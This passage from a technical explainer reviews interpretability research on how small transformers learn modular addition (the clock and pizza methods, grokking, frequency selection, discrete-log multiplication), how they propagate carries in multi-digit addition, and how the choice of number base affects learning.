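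A wrong answer that scores nearly as high as the right one at one frequency rarely does so at another. At $k = 35$, the answer eight above the right one scores −0.990, which nearly cancels its high score at $k = 14$. Nanda and colleagues found five frequencies in their main network: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 away in either direction, score about 2.6.

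### Evidence for the method

A Fourier transform rewrites any list of values as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each wave. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the vectors of the 113 number tokens. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength, and the later parts of the network used five of them. The same five appeared in the weights that connect the neurons to the answers. The scoring formula, fitted to all the network's output scores, explained 95% of their variance.

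The evidence so far, like a probe's, shows that the network contains waves but not that it uses them, so the researchers intervened. They measured the effect on the loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives the right answer a lower probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the components at the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%. The neurons' output carries the cosines and sines in ten directions, and removing these directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess.

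When an ablation leaves only the proposed method in place and improves the result, the usual doubt about ablation doesn't apply, namely that the damage may come only from unfamiliar inputs.

The network also answered every unseen pair correctly. Its average loss on those roughly 8,900 pairs was $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, and a single wrong answer would have raised that average at least three hundredfold. The evidence is weaker for individual neurons. Simple expressions in one frequency account for at least 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons, but fit the other 79 less well. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same general method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks.

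### What happens during the delay

Knowing the frequencies allowed Nanda and colleagues to look back at earlier stages of training. They tracked how well the network would do with only its five final frequencies, and how well it would do on the training set without them. The two measures divide the run into three phases:

| Epochs | What the network does |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training set and makes no use of the five frequencies. |
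| 1,400 to 9,400 | It builds up the circular method, while accuracy on unseen pairs stays low. |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removes the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumps. |

The network has therefore largely learned the method before its test results show it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other operations, attributes the late jump in test performance to noise from what remains of the memorised solution, which interferes with the general solution until the general one is strong enough to compete.

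On this account, weight decay drives the last two phases because the circular method needs smaller weights than a memorised table. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in networks without weight decay or some other form of regularization. Yet Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step example. Nanda and colleagues speculate that sudden instabilities, which are common in such runs, have a similar effect.

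The effect of training-set size fits the same explanation. Networks trained on 60% or more of the table generalized at once, while those trained on 20% or less had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. Memorising gets harder as the training set grows, while the circular method stays about as hard to learn.

### The pizza method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, gave the method of Nanda and colleagues its usual name, the clock, and asked whether networks always find it. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed the attention so that both numbers always got equal weight. That network cannot multiply in its attention layer. All it can do there is average the two numbers' vectors, which gives the midpoint between two points on the circle:

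$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2} \times \left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

On a clock face, the midpoints of all pairs of hours with the same sum modulo 12 lie on one line through the centre, and each sum has a different line. For example, the pairs (10, 3), (0, 1) and (6, 7) all add up to 1 modulo 12. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. The midpoint of 0 and 1 lies in the same direction but close to the rim, and that of 6 and 7 lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. The lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name "pizza".

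To read off the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle. Both 15° and 195° then become 30°, the angle for 1 o'clock. Zhong and colleagues point out that $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, so the network can do this with absolute values. Those are easy to build from its neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. The resulting score at one frequency is

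$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

which is the clock's score times a factor that depends on the difference between the two numbers.

That factor is the method's weakness. On a clock, the points for 0 and 6 are opposite each other, as are those for 1 and 7, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are 6 and 8. No pairs are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but nearly opposite ones have midpoints close to the centre, where the slices are thin. Using several frequencies helps, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only the strongest circle in the fixed-attention network, its accuracy was 32.8%. It was 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six. The network with ordinary attention needed only three circles for 100%.

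They then used three tests to tell the methods apart.

- **Response to small changes.** In the pizza method, the two numbers' vectors affect a score in the same way, because the network adds them first. In the clock method they generally do not. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the fixed-attention network measured 99.37% and the ordinary one 33.36%.
- **Dependence on the difference.** The pizza's score for the right answer should vary with $a - b$. On a measure that runs from 0 for complete dependence to 1 for none, the networks measured 0.17 and 0.85.
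- **Fit of the formulas.** With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75%.

Networks with partly fixed attention switched from one pattern to the other as the share of ordinary attention increased, and wider networks switched at a higher share. The two methods did not account for every network. Only about a third of the successful one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in circles clean enough to meet the researchers' strict criterion. Others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

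### Do the clock and the pizza differ?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later described both methods as versions of one procedure, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). That theorem lets us identify a number from 0 to 11 by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. If the first remainder is 1, the number is 1, 4, 7 or 10, and if the second is 2, it is 2, 6 or 10. A number with both remainders must be 10, the only one in both lists.

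Because 113 is prime, the networks use an approximate version. A neuron tuned to one frequency is active for a group of answers close together on that frequency's circle. Another frequency puts different answers close together, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six random frequencies are enough for modulus 113 to give the right answer a lead of at least 0.6 over every wrong one, with 90% probability. A modulus ten times as large needs about two more frequencies. The researchers found the same slow growth in networks with and without attention.

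Each frequency resembles a heuristic in that it would be unreliable alone, but a handful of them together give the correct answer for every entry in the addition table. The method still counts as an algorithm, and its intermediate step is the angle of the sum.

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) raises a second objection, this one to the clock itself. It examines the inputs to the neurons just after attention, where a typical neuron receives a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. If the two waves have the same starting angle, or phase, in every neuron, then all the inputs at that frequency lie on the pizza's disc of midpoints. If the phases are independent, the inputs form the surface of a doughnut, on which $a$ and $b$ remain separate. Under these assumptions, the neurons can never receive the angle of the sum already computed,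 whereas in a pure clock they would.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the same disc in both, accounting for more than 99% of the variance within the frequency they examined. They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs. In the transformers with ordinary attention and those with fixed attention, the phases matched closely in most neurons, and the two distributions were nearly the same. They conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

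Most of the earlier evidence still holds. Nanda and colleagues found the angle of the sum in the neurons' output, and their ablations show that the answers depend on it. The dispute is about how the network computes that angle. The disc may not settle this, because a component with less than 1% of the variance can still affect the answer, and the two published networks did give different results on the test of small changes.

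The third of Zhong and colleagues' tests has a problem of its own. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, constructed one set of scores from the pure clock formula and another from the pure pizza formula. Each formula explained 81% of the variance in the other's scores. The reason is that the two differ only by the factor $|\cos|$, which averages $2/\pi$ and whose square averages one half, so the shared part is

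$$\frac{(2/\pi)^2}{1/2} = \frac{8}{\pi^2} \approx 0.81$$

A good fit to one formula is therefore weak evidence against the other. Nanda and colleagues reported that the clock formula explained 95%, which is more than it could explain in a network that followed the pizza formula exactly. But in the standard networks of Sager and colleagues, the clock formula explained only 57%, which is compatible with either formula.

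Two other statistics did separate them. Adding the pizza formula to the clock formula improved the fit by at most 0.12 percentage points for the networks, against 19 points for the artificial pizza. The networks' scores for the right answer also hardly depended on $a - b$, measuring at least 0.97 on Zhong and colleagues' scale. None of the networks was a pizza by these tests, even though those in the main comparison had no attention. Those networks received the two numbers through separate inputs, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the doughnut, with little dependence on $a - b$, in networks of that type. Whether a network looks like a clock may therefore depend less on attention than on whether it adds the two numbers' vectors at the start.

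The researchers agree that these networks place numbers on circles, use several frequencies and arrive at the angle of the sum. Whether there is one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm.

### How training selects the frequencies

Networks learn to use waves during training, without being programmed to. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens in two-layer networks without attention, which add the two numbers' vectors before passing the sum to the neurons. At the start, each neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. During training, the frequency that starts out strongest, and whose phases in the input and output weights are closest to matching, grows exponentially faster than the rest until the neuron responds to it alone. The researchers compare this to a lottery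 because the random starting weights determine which frequency wins.

They also explain how neurons can multiply without attention. For the proofs, they mostly assume neurons that square their input. If a neuron receives a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, both with phase $\phi$, then squaring the total produces several terms, including

$$\cos\left(w(a+b) + 2\phi\right)$$

which contains the sum. The phase has doubled, and in the trained networks the phase of a neuron's output weights was indeed twice that of its input weights. The unwanted terms differ from neuron to neuron. When the phases are spread evenly around the circle, most of these terms cancel, as errors do in a majority vote. What remains at each frequency is the pizza score with a square in place of the absolute value.

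Added up over all frequencies, that score peaks at the right answer and has two false peaks about half as high, at $2a$ and $2b$. For 3 + 5, the false peaks are at 6 and 10. The right answer still scores highest, although He and colleagues call the sum a "flawed" indicator.

This analysis starts by describing the weights as waves. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, instead derive the waves from the training data. In the addition table, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. Waves are the patterns that change only in phase under every such shift, so early in training each frequency grows almost independently of the others. Weight decay sets a threshold that a neuron must pass to survive. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues gave a tenth of the training examples random answers. Without weight decay, the network memorised those along with the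 rest and got none of the test questions right. With moderate weight decay, it learned to add and ignored the random answers, and with twice that amount it failed to learn.

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a single neuron trained on the whole table without weight decay need not end up with one frequency, even if it is active at the start. Memana found starting weights for which the neuron is active on only one pair of numbers. Training then switches it off completely, and its weights stop changing with their strength divided equally among all the frequencies. With modulus 113, each of the 56 frequencies has less than 2% of the total. The starting weights need not be exact, so this happens with a positive probability. According to an appendix drafted by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, the neuron can also stay active forever while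 memorising a single entry.

One neuron could never learn the table, and Memana does not dispute that larger networks develop waves. In a network with hundreds of neurons, it matters little if a few switch off or memorise one entry. But the counterexample rules out an explanation in which every neuron inevitably finds a frequency by itself.

Training also affects how many neurons take part. After standard training, Sager and colleagues' networks used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. When the researchers gave every neuron a learning signal of equal size, the figure rose to 254, and the checks still showed the same periodic method. Knowing the method therefore tells us little about which neurons carry it out.

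### Multiplication as addition under other names

The circular method also works for multiplication, if the network puts the numbers on the circle in a different order. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3, starting from $3^0$, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. To multiply 6 by 4, we add their logarithms, 3 and 4, and get 7, which is 1 modulo 6. The answer is $3^1 = 3$, which is the remainder when 24 is divided by 7.

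Multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo a prime $p$ is therefore the same as addition modulo $p - 1$ with the numbers renamed. Power and colleagues noted in 2022 that the two tasks are indistinguishable to a network that receives numbers as arbitrary symbols. But early analyses of trained networks seemed to show a difference. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) describes a few dominant frequencies in addition but a different pattern in multiplication, biased towards either cosines or sines.

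Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a transformer like that of Nanda and colleagues on multiplication modulo 113. With the numbers in their usual order, the Fourier transform showed energy spread over all frequencies, and none of the 512 neurons had a clear frequency. With the numbers ordered by their discrete logarithms, four frequencies stood out, and 496 neurons had a clear frequency. The same structure appeared for ten primes, and in about 80% of the training runs modulo 113.

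The network only has to place 112 symbols around a circle in the order that works for this table. That order is logarithmic, but the network does not have to calculate any logarithms. Nguyen's evidence is weaker than the evidence for addition because it consists of spectra, not ablations. Still, it shows that the same weights can look like noise or like a few clean waves, depending on how the analyst orders the numbers. Failing to find structure is therefore poor evidence that a network has only memorised answers or uses a loose set of heuristics.

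### No columns and no carries

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce an exact method that nobody taught the network. The networks were trained on arbitrary symbols and correct answers, with no mention of angles. Researchers understand the learned method well enough to predict what happens when they remove parts of it.

This method does not use place value, however. Each number is one token, represented as one set of points on circles, so there are no digits to line up and no leading digit that depends on the last one. A network trained modulo 113 has no vector for 114, so it can't be tested on longer numbers. Circles also appear inside language models, many of which likewise read a number such as 478 as a single token.

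Wrapping around also discards the carry, which column addition needs. In the units column of 478 + 356, adding 8 and 6 modulo 10 gives the correct digit, 4. But 2 + 2 also gives 4, and only 8 + 6 produces a carry to the tens column. A network that used the circular method in every column would still need a separate way to find the carries.

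## Do small transformers trained on multi-digit addition learn to carry?

Unlike modular addition, multi-digit addition requires carrying, and a transformer that writes the leading digit first has to resolve all the carries within a fixed number of layers. The school method takes as many steps as there are columns, so for long numbers the network needs a method with fewer steps.

### Three labels for a column

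Such a method first labels each column from its own two digits. A column that sums to 8 or less *stops* a carry, one that sums to 10 or more *starts* one, and one that sums to 9 *passes on* any carry it receives.

We can then treat two neighbouring columns as one wide column with its own label. In 55 + 44, both columns pass on a carry, and so does the pair, since 99 becomes 100 only if a carry arrives. The table gives the pair's label in every case.

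| Higher column | Lower column stops | Lower column passes on | Lower column starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | stops | stops | stops |
| passes on | stops | passes on | starts |
| starts | starts | starts | starts |

A pair of columns takes the higher column's label unless that label is "passes on", in which case it takes the lower column's. The order of the columns matters. If the higher column is labeled "stops" and the lower one "starts", the pair is labeled "stops", but swapping the two labels makes it "starts".

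The grouping does not matter. Write $X \circ Y$ for the label of a pair with $X$ as the higher column. For three columns,

$$(X \circ Y) \circ Z = X \circ (Y \circ Z)$$

Both sides equal $X$ if $X$ stops or starts a carry, and $Y \circ Z$ if $X$ passes it on. This property, called associativity, holds because each label is a function that turns an incoming carry into an outgoing one ("always 0", "always 1" or "unchanged"), and applying functions one after another is always associative.

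We can therefore combine the columns in any grouping. With eight columns, we can combine neighbours into four pairs, the pairs into two blocks and the blocks into one, which takes three rounds. A thousand columns take ten rounds. Some extra combinations along the way give the carry into every column, not only the last. No carry enters the units column, so a sum of 9 there counts as "stops". Computer hardware has long used this idea, called carry-lookahead, and Charles Babbage designed a mechanism to anticipate carries in the nineteenth century. Engineers call the three labels kill, generate and propagate, the terms used in *A logarithmic-depth quantum carry-lookahead adder*.

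Attention is faster because a head can compare all the columns at once, find the nearest lower column that does not just pass on a carry, and copy its label. For the first digit of 555 + 448, it would skip the hundreds and the tens and copy "starts" from the units. A transformer could do this in two layers, one to combine the digits in each column and label the column, and one to find the column whose label should be copied.

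### Exact solutions with few layers

The same trick works far beyond addition, as Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved. They studied machines that read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a state, which changes by a fixed rule:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the symbol at step $t$, $q_t$ is the state after that step, and $\delta$ is the rule. In column addition, the symbols are the columns, read from right to left, and the state is the carry, 0 or 1.

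A transformer could imitate such a machine step by step, with one layer for each symbol. Liu and colleagues use the word "shortcut" for a network that produces exactly the same states with far fewer layers than symbols. These shortcuts are right on every sequence of the given length, so they count as algorithms. Geirhos and colleagues use the word in almost the opposite sense, for shortcuts that fail on unusual inputs.

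Their first theorem shows that a transformer can imitate any machine with finitely many states, using a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length, by combining functions in a tree as above. A second theorem shows that for a large class of machines, the number of layers doesn't need to grow with the length. The proof breaks each machine into counters that wrap around and one-bit memories, either of which a single transformer layer can imitate. The carrying machine is already a one-bit memory, since each column sets the carry to 0, sets it to 1 or leaves it unchanged.

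The theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but training might not find them. So Liu and colleagues trained transformers of up to 16 layers on 19 machines, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every machine, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind.

Accuracy dropped on sequences unlike those in training. One machine tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, which doesn't require knowing the total. The trained transformers seemed to count all the 1s first and then work out whether the total was odd, and they made mistakes when that total had been rare in training. Liu and colleagues conclude that an exact parallel solution, when only partly learned, can behave like a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues. In multi-digit addition, the rare quantity could be the distance to the column that decides the carry.

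The parameters for an exact solution can be very few. In 2026, Papailiopoulos ran a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. The smallest entry with hand-set parameters has one layer and ten parameters, while the smallest on his list that learned from data has 62. Both answered all the test questions, which include some of the longest possible carry chains. (The contest allows entrants to choose the format, for instance by reversing the digits.)

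Another entry with hand-set weights, which has 36 parameters, appears to work without labels. Its attention weights shrink tenfold with each position, so the digits contribute in proportion to their place values. The network can then check whether the lower columns together add up to at least 1 in the next place. This method is also exact in principle, but the largest sum without a carry may be only a billionth less than the smallest sum with one, which is presumably why the entry uses high-precision arithmetic.

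### One layer sees two columns down

Quirke and Barez (2023) published the first detailed study of a trained network of this kind, *Understanding Addition In Transformers*. They trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads on five-digit sums. Each digit was one token, and the model wrote the answer from left to right. It got about 99% of sums right.

Each answer digit had its own learning curve, which suggested that the network treats the digits as largely separate tasks. Ablation supported this. Erasing what the network had computed before the equals sign made no difference, so all the useful computation happens at the equals sign and the five positions after it. At each of these six positions, the network computes mainly one digit of the answer.

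For example, the model uses three heads to compute the thousands digit. The first reads the thousands column and outputs the sum of its digits, without any carry. The second reads the hundreds column and indicates whether it starts a carry, sums to 9 or does neither. The third reads the tens column and indicates only whether it starts a carry. These outputs have 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, and Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP has memorised the right digit for each. They did not test this, but they did ablate the heads. Ablating the first raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

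This method computes each digit without using any column more than two places to its right. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the tens and hundreds both sum to 9, so the leading 1 depends on a carry from the units, three columns to its right. Quirke and Barez predicted from their analysis that the network would fail on such sums, and it did.

We can check this account against the overall error rate. A program that looks exactly two columns down gets about 1.35% of random five-digit sums wrong. When Quirke and colleagues reproduced the one-layer network in later work with Neo, it failed on 12,621 of a million questions, or 1.26%. If those were random sums, carries from too far away could explain nearly all of its mistakes. The account fits individual sums less well. For 555 + 446 = 1001, they give the network's answer as 0901, which gets the first two digits wrong, while the two-column program would get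 only the first wrong.

So the one-layer network uses a shortcut in the ordinary sense. It closely resembles the three-column program but uses one fewer column.

### Two layers divide the work

With a second layer, a network can label the columns first and then compare them. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained small networks on three-digit sums with totals below 1,000. These networks read the whole question at once and give all the answer digits together, so they don't have to write the leading digit first. One-layer networks never reached perfect accuracy, but all six two-layer networks in the main experiment did.

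In the two-layer networks, attention in the first layer brings together the two digits of each column. Kruthoff plotted the networks' internal vectors along the directions in which they vary most. After the first layer, the vectors form three groups, one for each of the three labels: sums below 9, sums of 9, and sums of 10 or more. The second layer's attention moves this information between columns, and the vectors regroup according to whether a carried 1 needs to be added. The final MLP then adds it.

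To test this division of labour, Kruthoff ablated the more important head of the second layer (which he calls the decision head) and the final MLP in turn. The table shows how often the hundreds and tens digits were still right, averaged over the six networks.

| Ablated part | Sums without carries: hundreds, tens | Sums with a carry into both: hundreds, tens |
|---|---|---|
| Decision head | 52%, 31% | 100%, 100% |
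| Final MLP | 90%, 95% | 14%, 1% |

The networks often added a carry where none was due when the decision head was removed, and mostly left out carries that were due when the final MLP was removed. The wrong digits were off by exactly one, whereas general damage from an unfamiliar internal state would have produced errors of many sizes. The result for the head is less certain than the one for the MLP because it varied a lot between the six networks.

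Kruthoff also narrowed carrying down to particular neurons. In one network, ablating about 86 of the 128 neurons in the final MLP completely removed the ability to carry but did not affect sums without carries.

However, the task is too short to show how a network handles carry chains. When a three-digit sum stays below 1,000, a carry can pass through only the tens column. A network that computed each digit from its own column and the two to its right would get every such sum right. Kruthoff found the same organisation in networks trained on four-digit sums, where chains can be one column longer. The three-digit networks did poorly on six-digit sums without further training.

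### A three-valued carry for long chains

Quirke and colleagues later trained 46 networks on numbers of five to fifteen digits. Of these, 16 learned addition, 7 subtraction and 23 both. Nearly all had two or three layers. Early versions failed on long carry chains, so the researchers added more examples of them to the training data.

They then tested each network on a million questions, and 29 of the 46 made fewer than ten mistakes. These included 13 addition networks, 14 mixed ones and 2 subtraction ones. Nine of the addition networks made no mistakes.

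Even this is a weak test of very long carry chains if the questions are random. A program that worked out each carry from only the six columns to the right would get about two in a million random ten-digit sums wrong, so it would easily pass. The networks also solve hand-picked cases that this program would get wrong, such as 5555555555 + 4444444448, but the main evidence that they resolve chains in general comes from their internal workings.

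From those workings, Quirke and colleagues derived an algorithm. It gives each column a value of 0 if it stops a carry, 1 if it starts one, and U, for uncertain, if its digits sum to 9. A combining step, TriAdd, keeps the higher column's value unless that is U, and otherwise takes the lower column's. This is the table of labels again in different notation. For 555 + 448, the quantities are:

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
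|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 | 5 + 8 |
| Last digit of the column's sum | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Three-valued carry | U | U | 1 |
| Resolved carry out of the column | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The resolved carry out of the hundreds is TriAdd(TriAdd(U, U), 1). The inner step gives U, since two uncertain columns are still uncertain together, and TriAdd(U, 1) gives 1, which is the first digit of the answer, 1003. For each later digit, the algorithm takes the last digit of the column's sum, adds the resolved carry from the column to its right, and keeps only the last digit of the result.

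This calculation starts with the highest columns, in the order the network reads them, whereas a person would start with the units. Both orders give the same result because the combining step is associative.

Subtraction fits the same scheme. A column needs to borrow if its upper digit is smaller than its lower one, doesn't if it is larger, and may need to if the two are equal. But subtraction can also give a negative answer, which changes every digit, so the mixed networks have to determine the sign as well. One of them starts doing this before the sign can be determined. A positive answer is more likely if the first digit of the question is 8 or 9. This network uses that pattern even though it is sometimes misleading, so a network can evidently keep a heuristic alongside a nearly perfect method.

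### The same parts in 27 networks

To see whether the networks run this algorithm, Quirke and colleagues first searched each one for a component, at a particular token position, that could perform each step for each column. The component had to attend to the right digits and come after the components whose results it needs. For the three-valued carry, its outputs also had to fall into three groups. The algorithm for six-digit addition imposes more than 30 such conditions. The researchers then ablated each candidate to check that the answers they expected to depend on it got worse.

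All 27 accurate networks that could add had every part of the algorithm, but one network might use one head for a step where another used two. Some networks also computed a simpler two-valued carry that the algorithm does not need.

Researchers who look for the parts of a known procedure may find them too easily, particularly when the same networks inspired the procedure. Activation patching provides more direct evidence. Quirke and colleagues used it on four of the networks, two that add and two that also subtract. When they replaced the activity that represents the deciding carry with activity from a question in which that carry was different, only the answer digit that depends on it changed. The digit did not change when the replacement came from a question with the same carry.

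They also moved the carry signal gradually from one value to the other. The answer digit switched abruptly at a threshold, rather than drifting or becoming uncertain. They saw this switch in addition networks of five sizes, from five to thirteen digits. We would expect this if the network fixes the carry at 0 or 1 before adding it.

The patching gives less clear evidence about how the network represents each column's own carry. It traced a signal with two values, for whether the column produces a carry by itself. Resolving a chain of carries takes a third value, because the network must also know which columns sum to 9 and will pass on a carry they receive. The evidence for this third value is that the components' outputs form three groups, but this does not show that later parts of the network use the distinction. The network might also identify the columns that sum to 9 from their sums,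 which it computes anyway.

### Keeping only the mapped parts

If the map of components is correct, the network should still add accurately without the components outside it. In a five-digit addition network, Quirke and colleagues counted 152 components, counting each head or MLP separately at every token position, and the map contains 48 of them. When they replaced the output of each of the others with its average, the network kept 94% of its original accuracy. When they kept 48 random components instead, it kept 0%. Mixed networks for six and eight digits kept 89% and 92% of their accuracy on addition.

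A harsher version of the test replaces the other components' outputs with samples of their outputs on other questions, which can feed the rest of the network wrong information. In the five-digit network, the mapped components then kept only 0.62, while the random ones still kept 0.00. So the map contains most of what the network needs for addition, but the remaining components can still affect its answers.

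The map was missing components used for subtraction. With only the mapped components intact, the six-digit mixed network kept about half of its accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer, and less on those with a negative one. Several heads supplied the borrow together, and removing any one of them had almost no effect, so a search that ablated one component at a time missed them. Restoring about ten of these components raised subtraction accuracy to at least 0.94. All of these figures come from one network of each type.

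### How the network finds the deciding column

In the published algorithm, the network resolves the uncertain values one after another as it processes the question. A two-layer network can't literally do this for ten columns, because that would take a chain of ten combining steps, each depending on the one before. Information moves between positions only once per layer, so what one position computes in the first layer can reach another position only in the second.

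The network must therefore resolve many columns at once, and the timing of the carries also suggests this. The three-valued algorithm settles every carry by the equals sign, but in the networks, linear probes detected the resolved carry later, at the positions where the network works out the answer digits. This would suit a method that labels the columns in the first layer and looks up the deciding one in the second. Quirke and colleagues showed that the right carry arrives and that the network uses it, but they could not show that any single head selects the deciding column. A head may find the column directly, or several heads may share the work in some other way.

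For most of the 27 networks, the evidence is the automated search and ablation, and the map becomes less detailed as the numbers get longer. At ten digits and more, the probes could not reliably show where the carry comes from. The paper does not claim that large language models add in this way.

### Did the extra carry chains produce the algorithm?

Perhaps the algorithm appeared only because Quirke and colleagues had enriched their training data with long carry chains.

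Adding hard examples to the training data was not enough by itself. Quirke and Barez added extra carry chains to the training data of their one-layer network, and it still failed on them. In a later paper, Quirke and colleagues report that more hard examples sped up training but did not reduce the final loss. Adding a second layer reduced it, provided that each layer had three heads rather than two. Elsewhere in that paper, they credit the extra examples with lowering the loss. Both statements can be true if the extra examples help only a network with enough layers and heads to use them.

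Enrichment is not always necessary, either. Kruthoff's two-layer networks reached perfect accuracy on ordinary sums, though only with short carry chains. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), networks trained on random sums of numbers below 1,000 also stayed generally accurate on sums with a carry in every column.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) tested networks on longer carry chains. The networks first learned sums of up to ten digits, then trained on their own answers to longer sums, up to 19 digits. Long chains were rare in their training. The test included at least 500 questions for each chain length, up to 20 columns. Networks that wrote the units digit first were almost perfect at every chain length, and those that wrote the leading digit first were right 80% of the time on the longest chains.

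The second figure is the relevant one here. A network that writes the units first can infer each carry from the previous column and the answer digit it has just written there, so a long chain of carries becomes a series of short steps. The networks of Quirke and colleagues write the leading digit first, so they can't work it out this way. In that order, ordinary training data seem to be enough for a network to learn a method that usually handles long chains, but not one that almost never fails.

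Extra carry chains may also make training more likely to succeed at all. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev and Claude (2026; Claude is Anthropic's AI model) describe one-layer networks with as few as 57 parameters that learned to add ten-digit numbers, units first. With an earlier training schedule, about one random starting point in ten led to a working network. After they raised the share of carry-heavy examples from 30% to 80%, all three starting points they tried worked. But they also changed how the extra examples were withdrawn. The old schedule removed them whenever accuracy rose and brought them back when it fell, which kept training from settling, while the new one phased them out at a fixed pace. With so few runs, we can't tell how much each change contributed.

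The best controlled comparison comes from a different task with the same algebraic structure. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of instructions to write a 0 or a 1 to a one-bit memory, ignore a symbol, or read the memory. Writing a 0 corresponds to a column that stops a carry, writing a 1 to a column that starts a carry, and ignoring a symbol to a column that passes a carry on. As with carries, one attention head would be enough to recover the stored bit, by finding the most recent "write".

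In the training sequences, 80% of the instructions were "ignore". The transformers made no observed errors on new sequences with the same proportion, but they made occasional errors when it was 98% or 10%. The error rate varied between training runs and even during a single run. More of the same training data, longer training and larger networks all helped a little. Including the rarer kinds of sequence in training helped far more, and Liu and colleagues then found no errors in 6 of 25 runs. The LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, made no errors in any of 100 runs, even without the rarer sequences in training.

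For transformers, the rare cases seem to matter most for making a usually successful method reliable, but they do not overcome every other obstacle. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers, using data with many carries throughout. Exact accuracy was 1% when the digits were adjacent and 89% in the best run with a space between them. The space before each answer digit gave the network a position where it could prepare that digit, and patching there could make it answer as if a different carry had arrived.

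Quirke and colleagues trained their accurate networks on data enriched with long carry chains, so the networks' success on such chains doesn't show that they learned the general rule from short ones. To find out, one could train the same two-layer networks without the extra chains and test them on each chain length separately. If accuracy fell on chains longer than those common in random sums, the networks would have learned a version of the one-layer shortcut that takes more digits into account.

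## Why are some number bases and carrying rules easier to learn than others?

The choice of base greatly affects how well a transformer learns arithmetic. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained the same small transformer on the same task in many bases, and its accuracy ranged from 61% to 97%. A network that had learned arithmetic itself should do about equally well in every base, because the base changes only how a number is written. The sum of 478 and 356, for example, is the same number whether written as 834 in base 10 or as 3510 in base 6.

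One explanation is that networks rely on shortcuts that only some notations allow. But any method that works on digits, even an exact one, may need more steps or information in some notations than in others.

### Common divisors and final digits

The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest whole number that divides both, so for 30 and 45 it is 15. Charton's networks took the digits of two numbers of up to a million as input and predicted their greatest common divisor. In base 10, the best network was right on 84.7% of random pairs.

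That figure overstates the network's ability, because 61% of random pairs have no common divisor except 1, so a network that always answered 1 would be right 61% of the time. Charton therefore also tested the networks on pairs in which each greatest common divisor from 1 to 100 appeared equally often, and counted how many of the 100 they could identify.

| Base | Accuracy on random pairs | Divisors identified, out of 100 |
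|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 11 | 61.8% | 2 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 27 |
| 31 | 61.3% | 2 |
| 420 | 96.8% | 38 |

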